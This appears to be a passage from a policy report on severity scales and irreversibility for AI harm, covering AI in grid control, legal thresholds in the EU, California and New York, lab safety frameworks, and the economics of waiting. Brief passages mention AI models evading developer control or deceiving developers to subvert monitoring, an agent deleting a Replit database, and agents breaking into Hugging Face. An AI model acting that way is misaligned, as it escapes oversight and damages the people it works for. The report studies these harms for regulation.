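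The victim of a computer break-in may not know what information was taken. In November 2026, someone broke into an unclassified system at the CIA. Associated Press journalists Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the agency had resolved the problem, but it was unclear what information the intruder had reached.

### AI in grid control

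Power companies mostly use AI for forecasts, inspections and maintenance. Errors in these tasks usually cost money. Utility Dive (2026) quotes a manager at Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that is adopting Google's weather model. If the temperature forecast is off by one degree, demand can differ from the prediction by about 100 megawatts, and buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

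Grid operators and researchers are also proposing or developing AI tools to advise control room staff. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) using machine learning to give its staff real-time recommendations. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that support operators, and Choi, of a US national laboratory, describes an AI program that analyses alarms. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, presents a similar assistant that explains alarms in plain English and suggests basic actions. None of these tools switches power lines on its own.

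EPRI claims that the design of its assistant eliminates hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Even without hallucinations, an assistant that relied on FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program in 2003 would have correctly reported no new alarms while three lines were dead. It would have needed its own measurements from the lines to detect that they were dead.

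AI can also affect the grid without working in real time. EPRI is developing an agent that would check and update the settings of protective relays, the automatic switches that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. An engineer is supposed to review its work, but a wrong setting could still go unnoticed for years, until the relay disconnects a healthy line on a hot afternoon, faster than anyone can react.

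Regulators have so far asked for information about AI more often than they have banned its use. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list every use of AI and disclose their rules for it, because the extent of its use "remains unclear". NERC's mandatory standards require trained, certified operators with the authority to cut demand, which limits how much control a company could hand over to AI. HSI, a training company, warns in *AI in the Control Room* that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not anticipate AI that keeps learning. The EU AI Act classifies AI that performs a safety function in the electricity supply as high-risk and allows its use under conditions.

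The practical limits may be stricter than the legal ones. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without such a record, investigators could not trace an AI error the way the task force traced the alarm bug.

For now, AI may endanger the grid more through the electricity it uses. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) describes many cases since 2022 in which data centres and similar customers unexpectedly disconnected. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia led data centres there to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Each data centre had sensibly switched to backup power to protect its computers, but the combined drop was bad for the grid because supply and demand must match from second to second. The driverless taxis that all asked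 for help during the San Francisco power cut had caused a similar problem.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, faults disrupted services at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these outages, though many people suspected it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not responsible. Most of the other companies have explained little, so outsiders cannot rule out AI in every case.

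If Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is right, AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. AI had helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Organisations hurried to install fixes, and Clayton said some of the NSA's systems did not restart properly afterwards.

CrowdStrike's failure is a reason to install updates slowly, on a few machines at a time. But Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to study new patches and work out which weaknesses they fix, so every day of testing also gives attackers a day to exploit those weaknesses. Installing an urgent patch in stages that last hours instead of weeks reduces both risks, provided somebody has already checked that the old version can be restored.

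## Legal and laboratory scales for AI harm

Engineers choose a severity class while they are still designing a machine. Lawmakers and AI laboratories use severity to decide which failures a company must report to a government and which possible harms are bad enough to hold back a model. Most of their scales are only a few years old, and their thresholds for severe harm differ widely.

### From hazard to disaster

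Many other frameworks borrow their terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an *incident* as one that has harmed people, property, rights or the environment. An incident is *serious* if, for example, someone dies or a power grid suffers "serious and irreversible disruption". It is a *disaster* if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed that group's capacity to cope using its own resources.

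The disaster test depends on the affected community as well as the harm. A fire that kills 20 people might overwhelm a village but not a large city. The category also has no upper limit, so it covers both the village fire and a nuclear war.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* uses these terms in a form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory but the number of deaths is optional, so one death and 157 deaths could both be reported as a "serious incident" with no death count. Perset and Aranda list reversibility as a dimension of harm, but it isn't among the form's four criteria on harm. They left each country to decide exactly what counts as serious because that depends heavily on context.

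### Serious incidents in European law

The EU AI Act has almost the same definition of a serious incident. It covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" applies only to the disruption of infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it forces people to rebuild physical infrastructure, contaminates soil or water, disables a substation that would take years to replace, or causes the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. The North American blackout of 2003 would not have qualified, because engineers restarted most of the grid within days. If AI had caused the blackout, it would still have been a serious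 incident because people died, but the company responsible might not have known about deaths that only appeared later in mortality statistics.

The Act's reporting deadlines amount to a second severity scale. A provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and two days for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A ruined substation must therefore be reported sooner than a death, which makes sense if the damage continues to endanger people.

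It is less clear which systems these deadlines already cover. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026 for high-risk AI in some regulated products. However, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives August 2028 as the new start date for the high-risk rules on AI in products, and December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company could have a duty to report before there is a binding test of whether that duty applies to its system.

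### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a frontier model must materially contribute to it in one of three ways:

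- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold would cover fifty-one serious injuries but not fifty deaths. The number came more from politics than from any study of harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a threshold of 100 deaths in the version New York first enacted, and the legislature then adopted California's number.

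The threshold for reporting is lower in some cases. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can also qualify before anyone is hurt, if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, but 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

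### Severe harm at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to track. The second version, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

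OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria. Tests must be able to measure the capability, there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and that harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

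This last criterion mainly excludes harm that is both slow and repairable, such as gradual economic disruption. Every death is irremediable, so a risk that could kill thousands of people meets it. Risks that meet all five criteria get a *High* threshold, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a *Critical* threshold, at which it could open unprecedented ones. These levels are based on what a model can do, so a model can be Critical without having harmed anyone.

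Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also rates capabilities. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could add to expected harm on a severe scale. It does not define "severe" by a number of deaths, which leaves the company more room for judgement and makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check. The two laboratories also disagree about slow harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version of its framework, while Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation a few months later.

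### Scoring incidents after they happen

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) tried to sort incidents more finely in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*. They coded each failure by its consequences, the degree of human intent, how preventable it was, and the stage of development at which it arose. The Therac-25 overdoses received the code CIP, for physical consequences to individuals. So did an accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray. The scheme is useful for finding causes but nearly useless for ranking harm, because the same code covers everything from inconvenience to loss of life, and "individuals" can mean anything from one person to all of humanity.

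In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a framework for identifying who was harmed, what the harm was, which AI system was involved, and whether that system was directly linked to the harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. For tangible harm, it also distinguishes events from near misses. This makes incidents easier to compare, but the framework doesn't rank them by severity, such as by the number of deaths.

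The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version with 1,498 incidents, each with 30 ratings from 0 to 5. The ratings cover different kinds of harm and separate direct, indirect and inferred severity. They put incidents in order of severity, but the gaps between neighbouring levels need not be equal, so averages can mislead. For example, a level 3 and a level 5 incident average to level 4, but if each level were ten times as severe as the one below, their average severity would correspond to about level 4.7.

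Some newer proposals start from the decision that a rating should support. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart for deciding which incidents need an international response. Its eight criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, and whether it crossed borders. For one criterion, which covers only irreversibility, users consider in turn whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state. When the researchers applied the flowchart to ten incidents, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

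### The nuclear event scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 cover incidents, and levels 4 to 7 cover accidents. A release of radioactivity equivalent to hundreds of terabecquerels of iodine-131 is enough for level 5, thousands for level 6, and tens of thousands for level 7.

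A scale on which each step represents a tenfold increase can cover a very wide range in few steps. If an AI scale used the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, the Texas City explosion would score 1.2, the Minab strike 2.2, and a nuclear war with 360 million direct deaths 8.6. The OECD's terms have only two categories for these three events.

The nuclear scale also has a better way to rate near misses. An event that releases no radioactive material can still reach level 3 if it used up most of the plant's safeguards against an accident. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The event was rated level 3, although nobody was hurt.

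AI researchers can't simply copy this scale, because radioactivity is measurable and AI harm has no common unit. Even nuclear ratings change as information arrives: Japanese authorities rated Fukushima at level 5 in March 2011 and raised it to level 7 the following month. Level 7 also has no upper limit, so Fukushima shares it with Chernobyl, which released several times as much radioactivity.

### Whether raters agree

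A scale is of little use if two people who read the same account choose different levels. The evidence on whether people agree is mixed, and little of it concerns the scales in the laws. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), people classified 150 incidents that affected children. Before discussing their answers, they agreed acceptably on the kind of harm but only moderately on whether an incident was among the worst cases.

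Raters agreed more often when they answered narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a payment system for AI agents, eight people rated separate features of each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from those ratings. These bands matched a reference rater's in 111 of 120 cases, and pairs of raters agreed 92 percent of the time.

High agreement can partly be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

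κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. If 90 percent of cases belonged in one band and 10 percent in another, two raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 82 percent of the time. An observed agreement of 92 percent would then give a kappa of only 0.56. *Beyond the Mandate* also used measures that correct for chance.

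AI raters can agree closely and all be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposed a severity scale for the actions of AI agents and had three language models apply it. Each gave the exact reference level more than 85 percent of the time. But whenever a later step made an earlier action worse, all three rated the sequence at level 4 instead of level 6, because they scored each sequence by its worst single action. Many serious accidents are sequences of this kind, and adding more AI raters would not correct the shared error.

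Severity ratings can also understate obvious harm, including deaths. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined ratings of self-driving incidents and found that 96 percent were in the two lowest categories, "negligible" and "minor". Neither the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 nor Uber's fatal accident in Tempe was rated "severe". Such data are a poor basis for judging whether self-driving accidents are getting worse.

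### Four cases on three scales

No authority has placed the following four cases on these scales. The placements in the table are this report's own, made by applying the published definitions to the known facts.

| Case | OECD terms (own placement) | EU "serious incident" (own placement) | California and New York "catastrophic" (own placement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab strike | Serious incident if AI contributed; arguably a disaster | Excluded as military, though the deaths would otherwise qualify | More than 50 deaths, but probably outside the definition because people approved the target |
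| Chinese ship report | Serious hazard | Excluded as military, and no harm occurred | Not met |
| Cruise accident | Serious incident | Meets the definition, but the Act's reporting duty does not extend to cars | Not met: one injury |
| Deleted database at Replit | Incident, for the lost work | Not serious, because the user restored the data | Not met |

The OECD's terms can put a strike that killed 157 people in the same category as an accident that killed nobody. The Cruise accident meets the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the strike falls outside the Act. The American threshold does not distinguish between the ship, the car and the database.

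The ship is the hardest case to place. The OECD's form lists its options in the order hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster. If this order were read as a ranking, an armed confrontation between nuclear powers that officials narrowly avoided would rank below a deleted database that its owner recovered. Hazards and incidents should have separate rankings, one based on what could have happened and the other on what did.

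### Near misses

Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. In its draft, the European Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities would receive many reports that need no action. This concern is fair, because a regulator flooded with reports of harmless errors may overlook an important one. But a filter based on harm also excludes near misses, which regulators could learn from before harm occurs. Aviation investigators examine serious near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame.

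A regulator could keep a high threshold for mandatory reports and accept voluntary reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Gomez and colleagues would require some reports before any harm occurs, when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. However, their flowchart excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they describe as a near miss.

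European rules for the largest general-purpose models are somewhat broader. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and stolen model weights. OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody was physically hurt. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

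### Small harms that add up

Both American laws count deaths from a "single incident". If a diagnostic tool used in 500 hospitals caused 100 additional deaths in a year, no hospital would come near the threshold, and most would see no deaths. European law would in principle treat each death as serious, but someone would first have to link it to the software. For AI in medical devices, the EU AI Act also limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device rules cover other harm.

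Gomez and colleagues found the same problem with non-consensual sexual images, which the chatbot Grok generated at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They would rate the whole series at a severity of 4 or 5 out of 5, though a single image might rate 2 or 3. But when they applied the scale's written descriptions for each kind of harm, the series reached only level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining categories.

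Perset and Aranda included the phrase "series of events" in their definitions so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. EU rules for banks go further and require them to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Combining incidents works if somebody recognises the shared cause and the period for counting them is long enough. A 30-day period would include only about eight of the 100 deaths from the diagnostic tool.

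Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule requiring a report whenever such users exist would apply permanently. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that companies measure the normal rate and report unusual increases, as banks do with fraud. A harmful but stable rate would never trigger such a report, so a regulator would also have to decide what rate is acceptable.

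### Thresholds in money

The American laws equate 50 deaths with $1 billion in property damage, or about $20 million per death. US transport regulators use roughly $13 million per life when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, 50 deaths would correspond to $650 million. OpenAI's threshold implies closer to $100 million per death, if "thousands" starts at 1,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" at $100 billion.

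Fixed monetary thresholds also give more weight to damage to expensive property. A failure would reach $1 billion by destroying about 3,300 houses worth $300,000 each, but it would have to destroy 100,000 houses worth $10,000 each. The European Commission's draft partly avoids this by considering whether the owner can still use the property, whether it can be restored, and how the loss affects people's livelihoods. The draft also says that damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Its other criteria require more judgement, and a company under a two-week deadline may prefer a fixed amount.

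### Military uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in its recitals are that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The American laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. New York's legislative findings give no reason for this, though a state has little power to regulate the federal government anyway. The nuclear event scale is for civil use only. Gomez and colleagues discarded their one case of military targeting because their flowchart follows such exclusions.

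These are reasonable arguments about who should regulate the military, but they have nothing to do with how severe its failures can be. International law can address whether the Minab strike was lawful, but it does not require anyone to record that a targeting system relied on a ten-year-old database entry, or to share that information with other militaries that use similar software. If the Pentagon keeps its investigation secret, no law or scale described here would make the error public.

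## How much weight irreversibility should have

One way to compare dangers as different as traffic and nuclear war is by expected deaths, the number of people a failure would kill multiplied by its probability. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might kill 5 billion in a bad case. If the chance of such a war is 1 in 4,200 a year, its expected toll is also about 1.19 million a year. That is a long-run average, and the actual toll would be zero in almost every year.

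The expected toll rises and falls in proportion to the probability, which nobody knows well.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths a year, if war kills 5 billion | Expected deaths a year, if war kills 360 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.024% (1 in 4,200) | 1.19 million | 86,000 |
| 0.9% | 45 million | 3.2 million |
| 7% | 350 million | 25 million |

The top and bottom rows use the lowest and highest figures in the ranges Barrett and colleagues gave for a war started by a false alarm. Depending on the row, nuclear war is a much smaller problem than traffic or a far larger one.

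Some people think a small chance of an enormous loss is worse than the expected loss suggests. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) avoids having to settle this by treating expected deaths as a minimum measure of the danger, since people who are averse to large risks would rate it higher.

The effect of AI depends on how much it changes the probability of nuclear war, which none of these figures measures. If such a war would kill 5 billion people, an AI system that added one in 5,000 to its yearly probability would add a million expected deaths a year, roughly cancelling the benefit of driverless cars that cut the world's road deaths by four fifths. A system that lowered the probability by the same amount would prevent a million expected deaths a year. Nobody has measured whether AI in early warning would raise or lower the probability.

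Counting expected deaths gives irreversibility no weight of its own, because a death on the road is as permanent as a death in a war. Giving it extra weight requires a further reason. Economists have offered one about learning, and philosophers have offered another about future generations.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether a government should preserve a redwood forest or let a company clear-cut it. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The OECD credits all three with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision. Sunstein and others often call it option value.

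Suppose that logging the forest would bring in $30 million in each of two periods. Left standing, the forest is worth $10 million in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth $80 million or nothing, and the government will find out which before that period begins.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut now | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million |
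| Keep the forest for good | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Wait, then decide | $10 million | $55 million | $65 million |

A government that compared only the first two choices would log the forest. But if it waits for the news, it can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth $80 million and log it for $30 million if it turns out to be worthless, which averages $55 million. Without the news, the best it could do after waiting is keep the forest for an average of $40 million, or $50 million in total, so the news is worth $15 million.

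Waiting wins here only because three things are true together. The government is uncertain, it will learn more, and it cannot undo the logging. If the forest could grow back at once and for free, the government could log it first and still make the better choice later, for a total of $85 million. Waiting also has a price. If logging brought in $40 million in the first period, cutting now would be worth $70 million and would be the better choice. More generally, waiting pays if

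*q* × *R* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the news will show the irreversible step to be a mistake, *R* is the loss that waiting would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of the delay. In the original example, 0.5 × $50 million is $25 million, and the delay costs $20 million.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. This assumption often fails for AI. Carmakers learn much of what they need to know by putting driverless cars on the road, so a ban would delay the information that could justify lifting it.

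The option value argument for waiting applies only partly to early warning. A military could run an AI system beside the existing one for ten years, without showing its output to anyone who might act on it, and count its false alarms. That is a good reason to wait before relying on it. But ten years without a mass attack would reveal almost nothing about how the system would judge a real one, so option value is a weak argument for waiting to learn that. The case for keeping AI away from the decision then has to rest on the size of the possible loss.

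### A precautionary principle for irreversible harm

Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible loss and are uncertain how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein summarizes this as "act, then learn", meaning that regulators take the precaution first and relax it if the danger turns out to be small. A military could apply the rule by keeping its trained warning officers and their separate links to each sensor even after AI software seemed to make them unnecessary. It would pay their salaries to keep the option of using them, because rebuilding the same skills after dismissing them might take years.

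The principle doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing irreversible harm. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate rule of taking special precautions against worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Sunstein also describes a different meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique that no amount of money can match, such as an extinct species. Decision-makers can use this meaning to recognize what they are risking, but not to work out how much to spend.

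The most common objection is that almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. Sunstein accepts this and adds that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. A country that replaces coal with nuclear power to protect the climate risks permanent contamination and can't recover the money it spends on the power stations. Fisher concluded that, in the abstract, uncertainty about the climate could justify investing either earlier or later. A military that refuses an AI warning tool also risks an irreversible loss, because its old system could produce a false alarm that starts a war.

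Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* answers that the risks on the two sides are not always equal. Its example is offshore oil drilling, which a country could partly replace by saving energy, at no appreciable risk. The objection therefore rules out a simple ban on irreversible steps, but regulators can still compare the likely size of the losses. The comparison is fairly easy for a machine with authority to launch missiles, since a country with hidden submarines can wait without losing much. It is harder for a tool that only helps officers recognise a faulty sensor.

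### Losing all future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a different reason to treat some losses as special in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts risks on a grid of scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole world to nearly all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Probability would be a third axis. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. An existential risk is crushing for all future generations, because it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

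Unlike the engineering scales, the grid distinguishes one death from a billion and a billion from extinction. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that the scope axis mixes how many people a disaster affects at one time with how many generations it affects. A leak that made one valley uninhabitable for centuries would be hard to place, because it would affect few people at once but many generations.

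Bostrom's main argument comes from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the first step, from peace to 99 percent, is the greater loss. Parfit thought the second step, from 99 percent to everyone, was a far greater loss because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, and each lived about a century, that would be 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times today's population.

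At that scale, even a remote chance of extinction dominates the expected loss. A full nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, but a one-in-a-million chance that it did would mean an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, twice the 5 billion deaths in the first calculation. Bostrom therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

This is different from choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do. As Bostrom points out, people who chose that way might as well enjoy themselves instead of trying to lower the risk.

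The argument depends on contested moral premises. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks nobody is wronged by never being born has no reason to count the 10¹⁶ lives. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends similar premises but concedes that other priorities, such as health in poor countries, become more pressing if those premises are significantly relaxed. The case for keeping AI out of launch decisions doesn't require them, because the deaths of people alive today are reason enough.

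Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block any project by claiming it had a tiny chance of destroying the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends taking unlikely disasters seriously if they are large enough, and it replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply works for accidental nuclear war, where Barrett's median estimate is 0.9 percent a year. It works less well for the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because that number is invented and nobody can check it.

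### Delay also kills

Waiting for better evidence can also cause deaths, and the research organisation RAND has estimated how many for driverless cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares deaths on US roads with and without such cars. The user supplies the important inputs, including when the cars go on sale, how fast they spread, how safe they are at first and how quickly they improve.

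RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, so most of the benefit comes from years when they are already very safe. The early start matters because it gives the cars time to spread and to learn from more miles.

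Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than releasing autonomous cars early, and it sometimes led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release was better in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. *The Enemy of Good*, the main report on the study, found that waiting could save about as many lives as early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

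This is a strong argument, because the people who die while regulators wait are as dead as those a faulty car would kill.

The study has weaknesses, however. It does not forecast how fast the cars will improve, and the early scenario's start date passed without such cars going on sale. A regulator also couldn't have known when cars were 10 percent safer. By the formula used earlier for Waymo, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 22 billion miles, which only a widely deployed fleet could drive. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best release date was probably somewhere between the two extremes. (Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND says this had no influence on the study.)

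The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that society might reject cars that saved many of their own passengers but killed more cyclists. This is a reason to check each group separately, but it hardly justifies keeping a much safer car off the road.

For early warning, the same argument could in principle be much stronger. If AI would cut the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, and such a war would kill 5 billion people, each year of delay would add 15 million expected deaths. That is almost 30 times the difference between RAND's two scenarios, and someone confident of that improvement would have a duty to hurry.

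But nobody has good grounds for such confidence, and deployment would not provide them. If driverless cars covered 1 percent of American miles and were 10 percent deadlier than human drivers, about 37 more people would die each year. Injury statistics would reveal the problem fairly soon, and the manufacturer could correct it. If an AI warning system raised the yearly chance of war from 0.9 to 1.2 percent, the chance of a war within ten years would rise from 8.6 to 11.4 percent. Most likely there would be no war in either case, and the officers might take the decade without war as proof that the system worked.

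RAND's result therefore does not carry over to early warning as a whole. It applies only to a technology that is known to be at least slightly better at the start, fails in small ways, and improves through use. Some supporting tasks come closer to meeting these conditions, such as checking whether outgoing warning messages match the sensor data. Engineers can test such a tool on thousands of ordinary messages, and delaying it without a reason would be a mistake.

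### Probabilities too small to trust

A developer might answer that its warning system is so reliable that the danger is negligible. Ord and colleagues explain why such a claim deserves suspicion even if the developer is honest. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

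Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which is about a thousand times the reported risk and accounts for almost all of the real risk.

The assumption that one report in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. In one sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, though many were slips in rounding or copying. The Therac-25's fault tree had a far more serious flaw because it omitted programming errors.

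Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in arithmetic, model and theory. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist gave an even smaller figure, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Even one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed would matter far more than that figure. An earlier collider had run for five years before two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. Their corrected risk estimate was still very low, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the risk is high.

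An error in a risk estimate can mean that the true risk is lower than reported, not just higher. Both are real possibilities for a risk of 10 percent, and Barrett's estimates could be wrong in either direction. But a risk reported as one in a billion can't be much lower, and it could be far higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove they are harmless. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

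An AI system that can influence a nuclear launch has a plausible mechanism for causing a mistaken war. If its developer calculates the chance of such a war at one in a billion per year, and the war would kill 5 billion people, the expected toll is five deaths a year. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation rests on a false assumption, such as that two sensors fail independently, and the yearly chance of war in that case is one in 100, the expected toll rises to about 50,000 deaths a year.

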